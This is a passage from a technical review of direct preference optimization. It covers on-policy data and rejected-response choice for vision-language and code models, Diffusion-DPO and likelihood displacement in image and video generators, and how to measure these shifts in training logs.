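Only the rejected responses in RLHF-V and MBPO are fully on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold, whoever wrote it.

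DPO can learn chosen responses that are strictly off-policy, but the KL penalty makes them hard to learn. Some researchers argue that DPO can't learn them at all, because the KL divergence goes to infinity when the trained model gives some probability to a response whose reference probability approaches zero. But the softmax function never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty stays finite. Suppose the reference model answers in a stronger model's style once in a billion tries, and beta is 0.1. At the optimum, the trained model would answer that way half the time if those answers had a reward 2.1 higher than the others, meaning that judges preferred them 89% of the time. If the reference model answered that way only once in 10⁵⁰ tries, the reward would have to be 11.5 higher.

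The factor σ(−margin) is a further obstacle because it can shrink a pair's contribution too early. Suppose the model's own answers have log-likelihoods around −150, while an equally long chosen response starts at −300. If training raises the chosen response to −250 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the margin is 5 and the factor is only 0.007. The pair then contributes almost nothing to training, although the model is still very unlikely to write anything like the chosen response.

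Yang and colleagues therefore make the chosen responses more likely before DPO starts. In their method, called OPA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. They then give LLaVA-1.5 two epochs of SFT on the corrected answers and on good answers from an existing dataset. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The DPO loss also includes image pairs and anchor terms. The table shows the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination.

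| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

The results for the larger model support the argument, because DPO lowered the rate by 4 points without SFT and by almost 9 points after it. In the smaller model, each stage helped, but SFT did not make DPO more effective, since DPO lowered the rate by about 12 points with or without it.

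It is similarly unclear whether the KL penalty kept the likelihoods from changing. Without SFT, DPO barely changed the likelihood of 200 heavily corrected answers, as Yang and colleagues predicted. But DPO also moved the smaller model very little after SFT. The average KL divergence per token between the models before and after DPO was 0.039 without SFT and 0.025 with it, while SFT itself moved the model by 0.276. The initial learning rate for SFT was also 20 times the one for DPO, which could explain much of the difference even if the KL penalty had no effect.

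OPA-DPO also made the descriptions less complete. The smaller model's coverage of the objects in the images fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models avoid uncertain statements.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

Cai and colleagues found that a text model's own mistakes are not the best rejected responses, so on-policy data is not always better. They trained Qwen2.5 models with SFT on correct programs by GPT-4o, then with DPO on about 24,000 further problems. In the DPO data, each chosen response was a correct program by GPT-4o, and each rejected response was a program that failed at least one test. Only the model that wrote the rejected program varied. The table shows the share of new problems solved, averaged over four attempts.

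| Size of trained model | More SFT, no DPO | Rejects from the same model before SFT | Rejects from the same model after SFT | Rejects from the best smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56.3% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 58.5% |
| 14 billion | 60.9% | 59.6% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| 32 billion | 64.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| 72 billion | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 67.5% |

The last column overstates the typical advantage of smaller models because it uses the best one, but all 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen model beat both kinds of self-generated rejects. Smaller models also took at most about half as much computation to generate the rejects. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% with rejects from a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.3% with rejects from its own pre-SFT version. At the three smaller sizes of trained model,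 DPO on the model's own mistakes was worse than more SFT on the chosen responses.

Cai and colleagues explain the result with a program that should return the largest number in a list. A weak model might write a program that returns the smallest number instead, so the model being trained learns from the pair to pick the largest. A stronger model's program might pick the largest number but wrongly replace a negative result with zero. Both programs in that pair contain the correct step, so the training updates to that step cancel, and the model being trained learns only to stop replacing negative results with zero.

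The source of the rejected responses also had a large effect on the gap. These are average changes in log-likelihood for the 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 512 problems.

| Author of the rejected programs | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, after SFT | −6.8 | −16.3 | +9.6 |
| The same model, before SFT | −8.2 | −44.4 | +36.1 |
| 3-billion-parameter model | −10.2 | −63.5 | +53.3 |

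The chosen programs became less likely in every case, and their likelihood fell most when training used the rejected programs that produced the best model. Here too, the likelihood of the chosen responses is a poor indicator of model quality.

These findings are compatible with the argument for OPA-DPO, which concerns chosen responses. Perhaps chosen responses should be close to what the model would write and rejected ones somewhat further away. But Cai and colleagues studied only code and mathematics, and a smaller vision-language model's errors might differ from a larger one's mostly in style.

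### Do the gains transfer to medical images?

Most results for vision-language models come from researchers testing their own methods. In their EACL paper *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared nine existing DPO variants on medical images. They adapted the variants to LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, which both have 7-billion-parameter language models. They built the preference pairs from 10,000 prompts per model and used the same prompts for an SFT baseline.

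| Accuracy on medical image questions | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 49.1% |
| SFT | 41.0% | 51.9% |
| Nine DPO variants | 39.0–42.0% | 49.6–53.2% |

Every variant improved on the starting model, but only 7 of the 18 results beat SFT. mDPO beat SFT on LLaVA-Med but scored below it on HuatuoGPT-Vision. The only variant that beat SFT on both models used rejected answers to which GPT-4o had added hallucinations.

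Writing radiology reports was harder. LLaVA-Med's reports fully covered 15.8% of the statements in the reference reports before SFT and 11.0% after it. Seven of the nine variants also reduced this share. The highest share, 18.3%, came from a variant that takes both responses from the model itself, which fits the case for on-policy data. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, however, no variant changed the share by as much as one percentage point.

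Expert reviewers found a larger benefit than the accuracy scores suggest. They checked 40 captions from LLaVA-Med and found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% before training, 85.0% after SFT and 50.0% after DPO with the inserted hallucinations. The share with only minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30.0%, and the number with no misreading rose from four to eight.

Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 new pairs around four common errors, such as confusing left with right or naming the wrong type of scan. GPT-4o changed only the relevant words, as in *VaPR*, and each image had a counterpart that differed in the same respect. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on image questions rose to 45.5% with ordinary DPO, 45.6% with only image pairs and 45.4% with both. The choice of pairs evidently mattered far more than the choice of loss. However, the prompts and chosen answers were also newly selected, and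 the comparison doesn't include SFT on those answers, so part of the gain may come from the selection.

### Hard or easy negatives?

The clearest evidence is that the easiest negatives don't help. When Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected programs with gibberish of the same length, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.9% of problems, no more than after further SFT. Using wrong programs for other problems raised this to 62.0%, and using wrong programs for the same problem raised it to 62.6%. So more than half of the benefit at this size came from general features of faulty code that were unrelated to the problem. Learning such features may be useful for programming, but a model can't use general features of the text to tell whether an image shows a cup on the table. There is therefore more reason to keep the wording constant in image pairs.

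Results on harder negatives seem to conflict partly because "hard" has two meanings. *VaPR* uses it for a rejected response that closely resembles the chosen one, while Cai and colleagues measure hardness by how likely the rejected response is under the reference model. For example, a rejected response that copies the correct answer but puts an elephant on the table closely resembles the chosen one, but the word "elephant" could be very unlikely under the reference model. Similar wording is also a risk because it can give the two responses similar hidden embeddings, which the CHES score links to displacement.

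The less likely rejected responses that worked well for Cai and colleagues were still plausible text. Programs written by the 3-billion-parameter model had an average log-probability per token of −0.29, or a typical token probability of 75%, compared with 92% for the trained model's own programs. CW-DPO and Gate-DPO reduce the influence of much less likely responses. Both findings can hold if the best rejected responses are plausible but not among the model's most likely answers.

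The evidence on inserted errors is mixed. Yang and colleagues argue that these errors help little because the model didn't make them. When they retested POVID, which uses inserted errors, its hallucination rate on AMBER was 34.3%, compared with 34.7% for the untrained model. But inserted errors worked for *VaPR*, and in the medical benchmark the only variant that beat SFT on both models used them. Differences between the tests may explain some of this. AMBER's descriptions can include anything the model tends to invent, while a question about a number or a side of the body tests the same kind of detail that the editor changed.

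## What changes when the response is itself an image?

Most image generators are diffusion models, and nobody can directly compute the probability that such a model gives to a particular image. DPO for these models therefore compares how accurately the model removes noise from the chosen image and the rejected one. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising both images.

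### Generating an image by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, developers mix random noise into an image and have a neural network predict the noise. Writing x₀ for the image and ε for the noise, the noisy version at noise level t is

x_t = a_t × x₀ + s_t × ε

where the share of noise grows with t. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt. Its denoising error is the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise that was really there. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it in each of many steps.

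Each step involves some randomness, so many different paths can lead to the same image. The image's probability combines all of them, and *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the integral this requires as intractable. Developers instead train on a lower bound:

log-likelihood of the image ≥ constant − weighted sum of denoising errors over all noise levels

Reducing the denoising errors raises the bound, and usually the likelihood with it.

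### From log-likelihoods to denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). As Li, Xu and colleagues explain in *Linear-DPO* (2026), the method gives an implicit reward to the whole path from noise to image, and this reward is a sum over the steps. In each step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution. The logarithm of that distribution's density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from its centre. The constant and the multiple are the same for the trained and reference models, so the difference between their log densities is proportional to the difference between their squared distances, and therefore to the difference between their denoising errors.

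Two approximations make the method practical. Nobody knows which paths the model would have taken to a given image, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished image and uses those noisy versions instead. It also trains on one random noise level at a time, which minimises an upper bound on the loss for the whole path. The result is

loss = −log σ(B × [rise in rejected error − rise in chosen error])

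B = beta × T × w(t)

Each rise in error is the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's on the same noisy image. T is the number of noise levels, often 1,000, and w(t) is the weight given to noise level t, which developers keep the same for all levels in practice. The expression inside the sigmoid replaces the reward margin. Both images share a prompt, so the normalising term Z cancels as it does for text.

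Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts the velocity, the direction from the image to the noise. Li and colleagues derive a loss of the same form with velocity errors in place of noise errors. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) had already described such a loss, using pairs made up of the images people picked as the best and worst of several generated.

The early experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 851,000 human comparisons of images from early generators. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison, Diffusion-DPO raised the automatic preference score HPSv3 from 3.71 to 4.38 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 6.66 to 7.16 on SDXL. SFT on the chosen images raised the smaller model's score further, to 4.73, but lowered SDXL's to 6.01. The chosen images were probably better than what Stable Diffusion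 1.5 usually produces and often worse than what SDXL can produce, so imitating them more closely isn't always desirable.

### Both errors can rise

Li and colleagues give 2,500 as an example value of B, far larger than the values of beta used for text. The invented example below uses B = 2,500 and averages errors over all the numbers that represent an image.

| | Chosen error | Rejected error | Rejected minus chosen | Margin | Loss |
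|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1000 | 0.1020 | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model 1 | 0.1010 | 0.1038 | 0.0028 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Model 2 | 0.0995 | 0.1023 | 0.0028 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same loss, although Model 1 has become worse at denoising both images and Model 2 has become better at denoising the chosen one. Model 1 corresponds to a text model in which both responses have become less likely. The loss is also very sensitive to the errors in this example, where a change of less than 1% in them raises the margin from 0 to 2.

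Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed the pattern of Model 1 in practice in *Diffusion-SDPO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic for 2,000 steps and tracked the two errors separately. Under Diffusion-DPO, both errors tended to rise, while the difference between them grew as intended. With prolonged training, the generated images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

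### Is a rising error the same as a falling likelihood?

A higher denoising error reduces the lower bound on the likelihood, but the likelihood may fall by less or not at all. *DiPOD* (2026) also describes an upper bound, and the two bounds together can sometimes show whether the likelihood fell. Suppose an image's log-likelihood lies between −1,000 and −980 before training. If it lies between −1,030 and −990 afterwards, it could have moved in either direction. A fall would be certain only if the new upper bound were below −1,000.

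Diffusion-DPO's average error also differs from the quantity in the bound, because the bound gives some noise levels more weight than others, whereas the loss usually weights them equally. A model that improves at the heavily weighted levels and gets worse at the rest could have a higher average error and a better bound.

The analogy with text models is weakest in explaining where the lost probability goes. When a text model gives one response less probability, other responses must gain it, but denoising errors have no fixed total, so a diffusion model can get worse at denoising every image at once. If the errors on the chosen and rejected images both rise, the model may have shifted towards other images, or it may simply have become a worse denoiser.

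Images do not always get worse when the chosen error rises. In Fu and colleagues' longer Diffusion-DPO runs, preference scores rose at first even though the chosen error was not falling. The scores levelled off or declined only later. This resembles the results for open-ended text, where a moderate fall in the chosen likelihood often did no harm.

Implicit rewards based on denoising errors are also weak predictors of preferences. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested them on 5,000 validation pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Its improved version of Diffusion-DPO gave the chosen image the higher reward in just over 60% of pairs, which was more often than existing methods did but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

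### Why the push against the rejected image can grow

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to a text model's scores is bounded, but the gradient of a squared error is not, because it is proportional to the distance between the predicted noise and the true noise. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) points out that training increases this distance for the rejected image and reduces it for the chosen one. The gradient from the rejected image therefore grows relative to the gradient from the chosen one. The sigmoid factor shrinks both gradients by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ratio.

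The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) reports that plain DPO lowered its loss in a flow-matching model by greatly increasing the error on rejected images, which often made the model's internal representations collapse. The developers added anchor losses to stabilise training. *Beyond Binary Preference* rescales the rejected image's gradient to match the length of the chosen image's gradient, much as reward calibration does in text models. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies Diffusion-DPO to trajectories rather than images, caps the rejected sample's contribution.

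### A safeguard for the chosen image

Fu and colleagues' method, SDPO, scales down the rejected image's gradient just enough to protect the chosen one. Let g₊ and g₋ now be the gradients of the chosen and rejected errors, and let λ be the factor that multiplies the rejected image's gradient. As at the lower edge of the disentanglement band for text models, a small step doesn't raise the chosen error as long as λ is at most |g₊|² / (g₊ · g₋). If the dot product is zero or negative, any λ is safe. SDPO sets

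λ = (1 − μ) × |g₊|² / (g₊ · g₋)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The constant μ adds a safety allowance. The table applies the formula to the earlier one-step example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5.

| Method | λ | Chosen error | Rejected error | Difference between the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 1 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| SDPO, μ = 0 | 0.8 | 0 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
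| SDPO, μ = 0.6 | 0.32 | −2.4 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| SDPO, μ = 0.9 | 0.08 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −0.7 |

A large allowance lowers the denoising error on both images and can narrow the difference between the two errors. Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9 in the runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both errors fell, as in the bottom row, but the difference still widened.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory because, to save time, Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the predicted noise instead of all the network's weights. These gradients are just the two prediction errors, and using them cuts a training step from 314 seconds to 184, compared with 183 for Diffusion-DPO. The allowance μ has to account for the mismatch between the two kinds of gradient. If the prediction errors point in different directions while the weight gradients overlap, the formula leaves λ at 1 and gives no protection.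 On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, the two versions produced similar values of λ during training and almost identical scores.

### Did the images get better?

The table shows average scores from two automatic judges, HPS v2 and ImageReward, on the same set of test prompts.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPS v2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS v2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
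| None | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| SFT | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDPO's safeguard helped a great deal, but SFT did slightly better on both scores. DPO-Positive, adapted from text models, scored 0.278 and 0.37, between Diffusion-DPO and SDPO. With μ at 0.9, SDPO uses at most a tenth of the push away from rejected images that the bound would allow when the gradients overlap, so it resembles SFT. Part of its gain probably comes from imitating the chosen images more closely. SDXL is the better test because imitation alone makes that model worse. SDPO improved on Diffusion-DPO there, but only slightly.

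The researchers also trained Ovis-U1, a newer model with 3.6 billion parameters that generates and edits images, on about 33,000 pairs. Diffusion-DPO barely changed its HPS v2 score (0.2986 before, 0.2997 after), while SDPO raised it to 0.3082. On GEdit-EN, an editing benchmark, SDPO raised the score from 6.42 to 6.60, while Diffusion-DPO raised it only to 6.43. These gains suggest that the safeguard also helps newer models, although the researchers did not include an SFT run to show how much imitation contributed.

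Li and colleagues instead argue that the sigmoid factor shrinks too soon for image models, which need many small updates to refine details. Their method, Linear-DPO, replaces the factor with 0.5 − 0.2 × margin, limited to the range from a small constant (such as 0.01) to 1. It also replaces the frozen reference model with a slowly updated average of the trained model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Linear-DPO raised the HPSv3 score to 5.25, well above SFT and Diffusion-DPO, but on SDXL it only matched Diffusion-DPO at 7.16.

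Linear-DPO's moving reference probably does more than its linear factor to keep training going, because the reference follows the trained model and so keeps the margin small. The linear factor is not clearly the reason for the gain, since for the same B it is smaller than the sigmoid factor at margins of 2 (0.10 against 0.12) and 3 (0.01 against 0.05). Linear-DPO still gives both images equal weight, so its loss does not prevent the chosen error from rising.

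### Displacement in video models

Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Margin*, report likelihood displacement in video diffusion models. They found that when a pair's margin was small, one update changed the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected videos by nearly the same amount, as happens in text models when the two gradients are nearly the same. They also call it displacement when progress stalls on pairs with large margins, but the definition used for text doesn't cover a chosen video that merely stops becoming more likely.

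Their method, PG-DPO, multiplies the rejected reward by

α = σ(K × (chosen reward − rejected reward) / rejected reward)

where K is a constant, and adds a term that keeps raising the chosen video's reward. The weight α should be smaller for pairs with small margins. The printed formula does this only if the rejected reward is positive. With K at 1 and a rejected reward of −3, α is 0.49 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.34 at a margin of 2, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues intend. In either case α stays below 1, so the method always weakens the push against the rejected video, as DPO-Shift does for text. Xu and colleagues report better results than existing methods, but the benefit may come from this general weakening and the added term rather than from adapting α to the margin. *Reg-DPO* (2025) takes a simpler approach for video and adds an SFT term.

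### Images made of tokens

Some generators produce an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, each representing a small patch. The probability of the image is then a product of token probabilities, as for text, and the ordinary DPO loss applies without a bound. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025) trained one such model, Show-o, on 10,000 pairs, each with a well-made and a poor image for the same prompt. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO on another such model, Janus-Pro.

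Training can be unstable even when likelihoods are exact. In *VCE*, Han, Gong and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train LlamaGen not to generate unwanted content, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. The rejected response was an image from LlamaGen that contained this content. A vision-language model described that image, leaving out the unwanted content, and LlamaGen generated the chosen response from the description.

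When Han and colleagues trained LlamaGen with the ordinary DPO loss, training collapsed. They attribute this to summing log-likelihoods over image tokens, which makes the gradients vary widely, and they stabilised training by averaging instead. But LlamaGen's images all have the same number of tokens at a given resolution, so averaging has the same effect as dividing beta by that number. A smaller beta might therefore also have prevented the collapse.

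## How can these shifts be measured in a training run?

Developers can detect most of these shifts by scoring the same held-out pairs before, during and after training, and recording the scores for chosen and rejected responses separately. For a vision-language model, they can score each pair again with the image removed or replaced to see how much of the increased gap between the two scores depends on the image. Scores on fixed responses can't fully show which other responses became more likely, so developers also need to sample the model's own answers.

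### Before training

The developer first sets aside several hundred pairs whose prompts don't appear in the training data. For each response, the developer stores the log-probability of every token under the reference model, not just the total. It also helps to sample one response to each prompt from the reference model and store it for measuring drift later.

Some pairs are useless for this purpose because their chosen and rejected responses are identical. Yang and colleagues give an example from UltraFeedback in which both are the single word "Female." The gap between them is always zero, so the pair adds a constant 0.693 to the loss and never counts as correct in reward accuracy.

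When prompts include images, the developer also needs to know which ones require the image. *DISCOVER* (2026), a method for selecting reinforcement learning data, compared a model's rewards with and without the image. The model solved 24.2% of the prompts from the text alone, and the image clearly helped on only 31.8%. If preference training increased the image's effect on log-likelihood by 6 units on the prompts where it clearly helped and changed nothing on the others, the average effect would rise by only 1.9 units. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this dilution.

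*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a similar test. It samples 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without, then takes the difference between the two success rates. If the rates are 75% and 25%, the difference has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the test is better for describing a dataset than for classifying a single question.

### What to log during training

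TRL, an open library from Hugging Face, already logs the main quantities. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists them under these names.

| Quantity | Name in TRL | Value before training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-likelihood | `logps/chosen` | Depends on the data |
| Rejected log-likelihood | `logps/rejected` | Depends on the data |
| Chosen implicit reward | `rewards/chosen` | 0 |
| Rejected implicit reward | `rewards/rejected` | 0 |
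| Reward margin | `rewards/margins` | 0 |
| Reward accuracy | `rewards/accuracies` | Not meaningful while the margins are zero |

If the implicit rewards clearly differ from zero before the first training step, either the reference model is not the same as the starting model or the two are scoring the text differently.

TRL evaluates held-out pairs only if the developer turns evaluation on. The option `eval_on_start` adds a measurement before training begins. Held-out measurements are easier to interpret than the training log, because each log entry covers different pairs. A batch of long responses can lower the average log-likelihood by 100 even if the model has hardly changed. The implicit rewards are less affected, because they subtract each response's log-likelihood under the reference model.

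Two other settings can make the log misleading. If `sync_ref_model` is on, TRL by default updates the reference model every 512 steps to a mixture of 60% trained model and 40% old reference. The logged rewards then measure changes from the most recent reference model, and only the stored values show the total change. TRL also cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default, so the end of a long response may be missing from both the loss and the log. Hugging Face recommends removing this limit for vision-language models, because truncation can delete part of the image.

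TRL does not log ranking accuracy, but Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to add custom metrics and code that runs during training. Twinkle's *DPOMetric* describes another library that also logs the reference model's log-likelihoods. In TRL, the developer can calculate these by dividing the implicit reward by beta and subtracting the result from the current log-likelihood.

### Totals and averages per token

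The DPO loss uses the total log-likelihood of each response, so totals are the right measure for explaining the margin. Per-token averages are better for comparing responses of different lengths, but the two measures can give opposite results.

| Response | Tokens | Change in total | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | +10 | +0.5 |
| Long | 400 | −40 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | | −15 | +0.2 |

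These two responses show likelihood displacement as defined so far, because their average total has fallen. Their per-token average has risen, however, because the short response gained more per token than the long one lost.

TRL's documentation describes `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen response, which could mean an average per token or an average of the responses' totals. Hugging Face's example code for a custom loss adds up the token log-probabilities. A developer can find out which is logged by comparing values on a fixed set of pairs with the default loss. If beta is 0.1 and `rewards/chosen` is −1.5, the average total has fallen by 15. The log therefore contains totals if `logps/chosen` has changed from −210 to −225, or per-token averages if it has changed from −0.70 to −0.75 with responses of 300 tokens.

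### Averages and distributions

Suppose 90 of 100 chosen responses gain 2 units of log-likelihood and the other 10 lose 38. The average falls by 2, although nine in ten responses became more likely. The developer should therefore also record the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of chosen responses that became less likely.

Yang and colleagues plotted the full distribution of response log-likelihoods for Llama 3-8B on held-out pairs. After SFT, most values were near zero, the highest possible. DPO greatly reduced this peak and moved many responses to lower values, which the average alone would not reveal.

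Even without a plot, the loss gives some information about the spread of margins. A sample log in walkinglabs' tutorial *Training Metrics* has an average margin of 0.34 and a loss of 0.60 at step 15. If every pair had a margin of 0.34, the loss would be only 0.54. The difference implies that the margins have a standard deviation of about 0.7, twice their average, so many pairs probably still have negative margins.

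Saving each training pair's margin also shows which pairs come to dominate training, as a small share did in Sasaki and Sato's experiments. Reading the pairs whose margins stay lowest is a quick way to find wrong labels.

### How much of the gap depends on the image?

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the log-likelihood gap into two parts:

gap with the image = gap without the image + image's contribution

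The image's contribution is how much the image raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response, minus how much it raises that of the rejected response. The developer measures both amounts before and after training, then subtracts the earlier values from the later ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the image | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| Gap without the image | 11 | 19 | +8 |
| Image's contribution | 1 | 1 | 0 |

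With beta at 0.1, the reward margin in this invented example is 0.8 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. These values would look good in a training log, but none of the gain depends on the image. If the gap without the image had risen only from 11 to 13, the image's contribution would have grown from 1 to 7, accounting for 6 of the 8 units gained.

It is safer to report the change in the image's contribution in absolute units than as a percentage of the gap's growth. If the gap grows by 2 with the image and shrinks by 4 without it, the image's contribution has risen by 6, which is 300% of the growth. The result also needs an estimate of uncertainty. If the change in the image's contribution varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20, the average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 1.

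Feng and colleagues argue that their loss overcomes insensitivity to images because it widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses when the image is present, and makes the chosen response more likely with the right image than with a damaged one. Neither change guarantees that the image contributes more to the gap. The table shows the gap growing without a larger contribution from the image, and the right image can raise the likelihood of the rejected response as much as that of the chosen one.

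### Removing the image or replacing it

A missing image is an unfamiliar input. If a prompt asks about "the picture" and there is none, the model may favour an answer that points this out, and the likelihoods of both stored responses may fall. Subtracting one likelihood from the other removes only the part of the fall they share. Training can also change how the model handles missing images, which would look like a change in how it uses real ones.

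The problem affects the theory too. *P²-DPO* (2026) defines visual information dependency as the average of

log [probability of the response with the image / probability without it]

over the model's own responses, and equates it with the mutual information between image and response. That is correct only if the probability without the image equals the average probability over the images that could have come with the prompt. A model that has rarely seen such prompts without an image may give a quite different probability. Averaging the response's probability over several real images comes closer to the definition.

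A mismatched image is still a familiar kind of input, and it can provide a more specific test. For example, if the chosen response calls a car red and the rejected one calls it blue, the developer measures the gap between the two responses with the original photograph and again with a similar photograph of a blue car.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the red car | 12 | 20 | +8 |
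| Gap with the blue car | −6 | 2 | +8 |
| Difference | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Before training, the model preferred the correct answer for both cars. After training, it prefers "red" even for the blue car. The image still has a strong influence, but training has added a preference for the chosen response regardless of the image. The gap without the image is the same in both rows and cancels in the subtraction, so this test doesn't require measuring it.

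The size of the result depends on the replacement image. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after its first training stage, changing the image but keeping the same question and answer about a cat. The visual information gain, which measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty about the text, was 0.923 with a matching image, 0.409 with a cat with one wrong attribute and −0.520 with a dog. The matching image's advantage was therefore 0.51 over the other cat and 1.44 over the dog. An unrelated photograph mostly tests whether the model recognises the subject, so a similar one is a better test of whether it notices details.

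Another option is to mask part of the original image. Feng and colleagues make 30 copies, each with a random 9% of the image masked, and keep the one whose CLIP vector is least similar to the original's. After training with these copies, the model hallucinated in 36% of its answers on MMHalBench, compared with 41% to 46% after training with black, cropped, rotated or block-masked images. This is some evidence that the masks remove useful content. But CLIP compares the images as a whole, so the chosen mask may leave visible a small detail that the question is about. A developer measuring these shifts could use a missing image, an unrelated one and a similar one, and have more confidence in a result that holds for all three.

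### Measurements on vision-language models

The log-ratio measures sometimes give conflicting results about what DPO does. In the earlier results from Zou and colleagues, the gap grew slightly more without the image than with it. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) instead measured visual information gain and the entropy of the model's predictions without the image.

| Training | Visual information gain | Entropy without the image |
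|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| SFT, then DA-DPO | 3.5 | 0.92 |

According to the paper, text dominates the DPO model's predictions, since their entropy stays low without the image. But DPO raised both numbers compared with SFT, which suggests that the image mattered more after DPO. The two studies are compatible because an image can raise the likelihood of the chosen and rejected responses equally. A photograph of a car raises the probability of both "red car" and "blue car", so it can provide a lot of information without helping the model choose between them. The image's contribution to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is therefore the better measure for preference training.

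Averages over whole responses can hide which tokens depend on the image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) compared next-token predictions with and without the image in answers to geometry problems, keeping the preceding text fixed. The most image-dependent 3.2% of reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence, so on average they were nearly 90 times as dependent on the image as the rest. For an image of a red car, one can similarly compare how much the image contributes to predicting the word "red" before and after training.

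*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises each response by its average token dependence and by the average over the half of its tokens with the lowest dependence. The second average shows whether the dependence lasts throughout the response. It would be a poor measure of success on its own, since many correct answers need the image for only a few words. Both measures take little compute because the model scores an existing response in one pass without generating text.

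These studies of individual tokens concern reinforcement learning, and few studies of DPO report such measurements before and after training. Behavioural tests can fill part of the gap, but they need more than one condition. Lee and colleagues presented 13 models with conflicting text and images, and reversing the order of the two sources reversed the preferred source for 8 models on one dataset and 6 on the other. Testing only one order could have led to the wrong conclusion about any of those models.

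### Finding where the probability went

Scoring a fixed set of alternative answers shows which kinds of response gained likelihood. For the red car, the set could include the following.

| Alternative answer | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the chosen response | Benign displacement |
| The reference model's most likely answer | Squeezing |
| The same sentence with a third colour | Probability moving to a new error |
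| "I can't tell from the picture" | More caution, not necessarily better vision |

The scores can exaggerate the practical effect. An answer whose probability rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵ gains 11.5 units of log-likelihood but is still too unlikely for users to see. The developer should also sample answers before and after training, using the same prompts and sampling settings, and count the outcomes that matter, such as refusals, wrong colours or unfinished answers. With 400 prompts and one answer each, a rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

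It is worth taking some of these samples early, because a harmful shift can be temporary, as in the single-token experiments.

### Estimating drift from the reference model

The logged implicit rewards cover only the responses in the dataset, so they do not estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. KL(π_ref ‖ π) can be estimated by storing responses sampled from the reference model before training and measuring their average drop in log-likelihood. If the average drop is 12 units, the divergence is about 12. Estimating KL(π ‖ π_ref), the penalty used in reinforcement learning, requires new samples from the trained model at each measurement.

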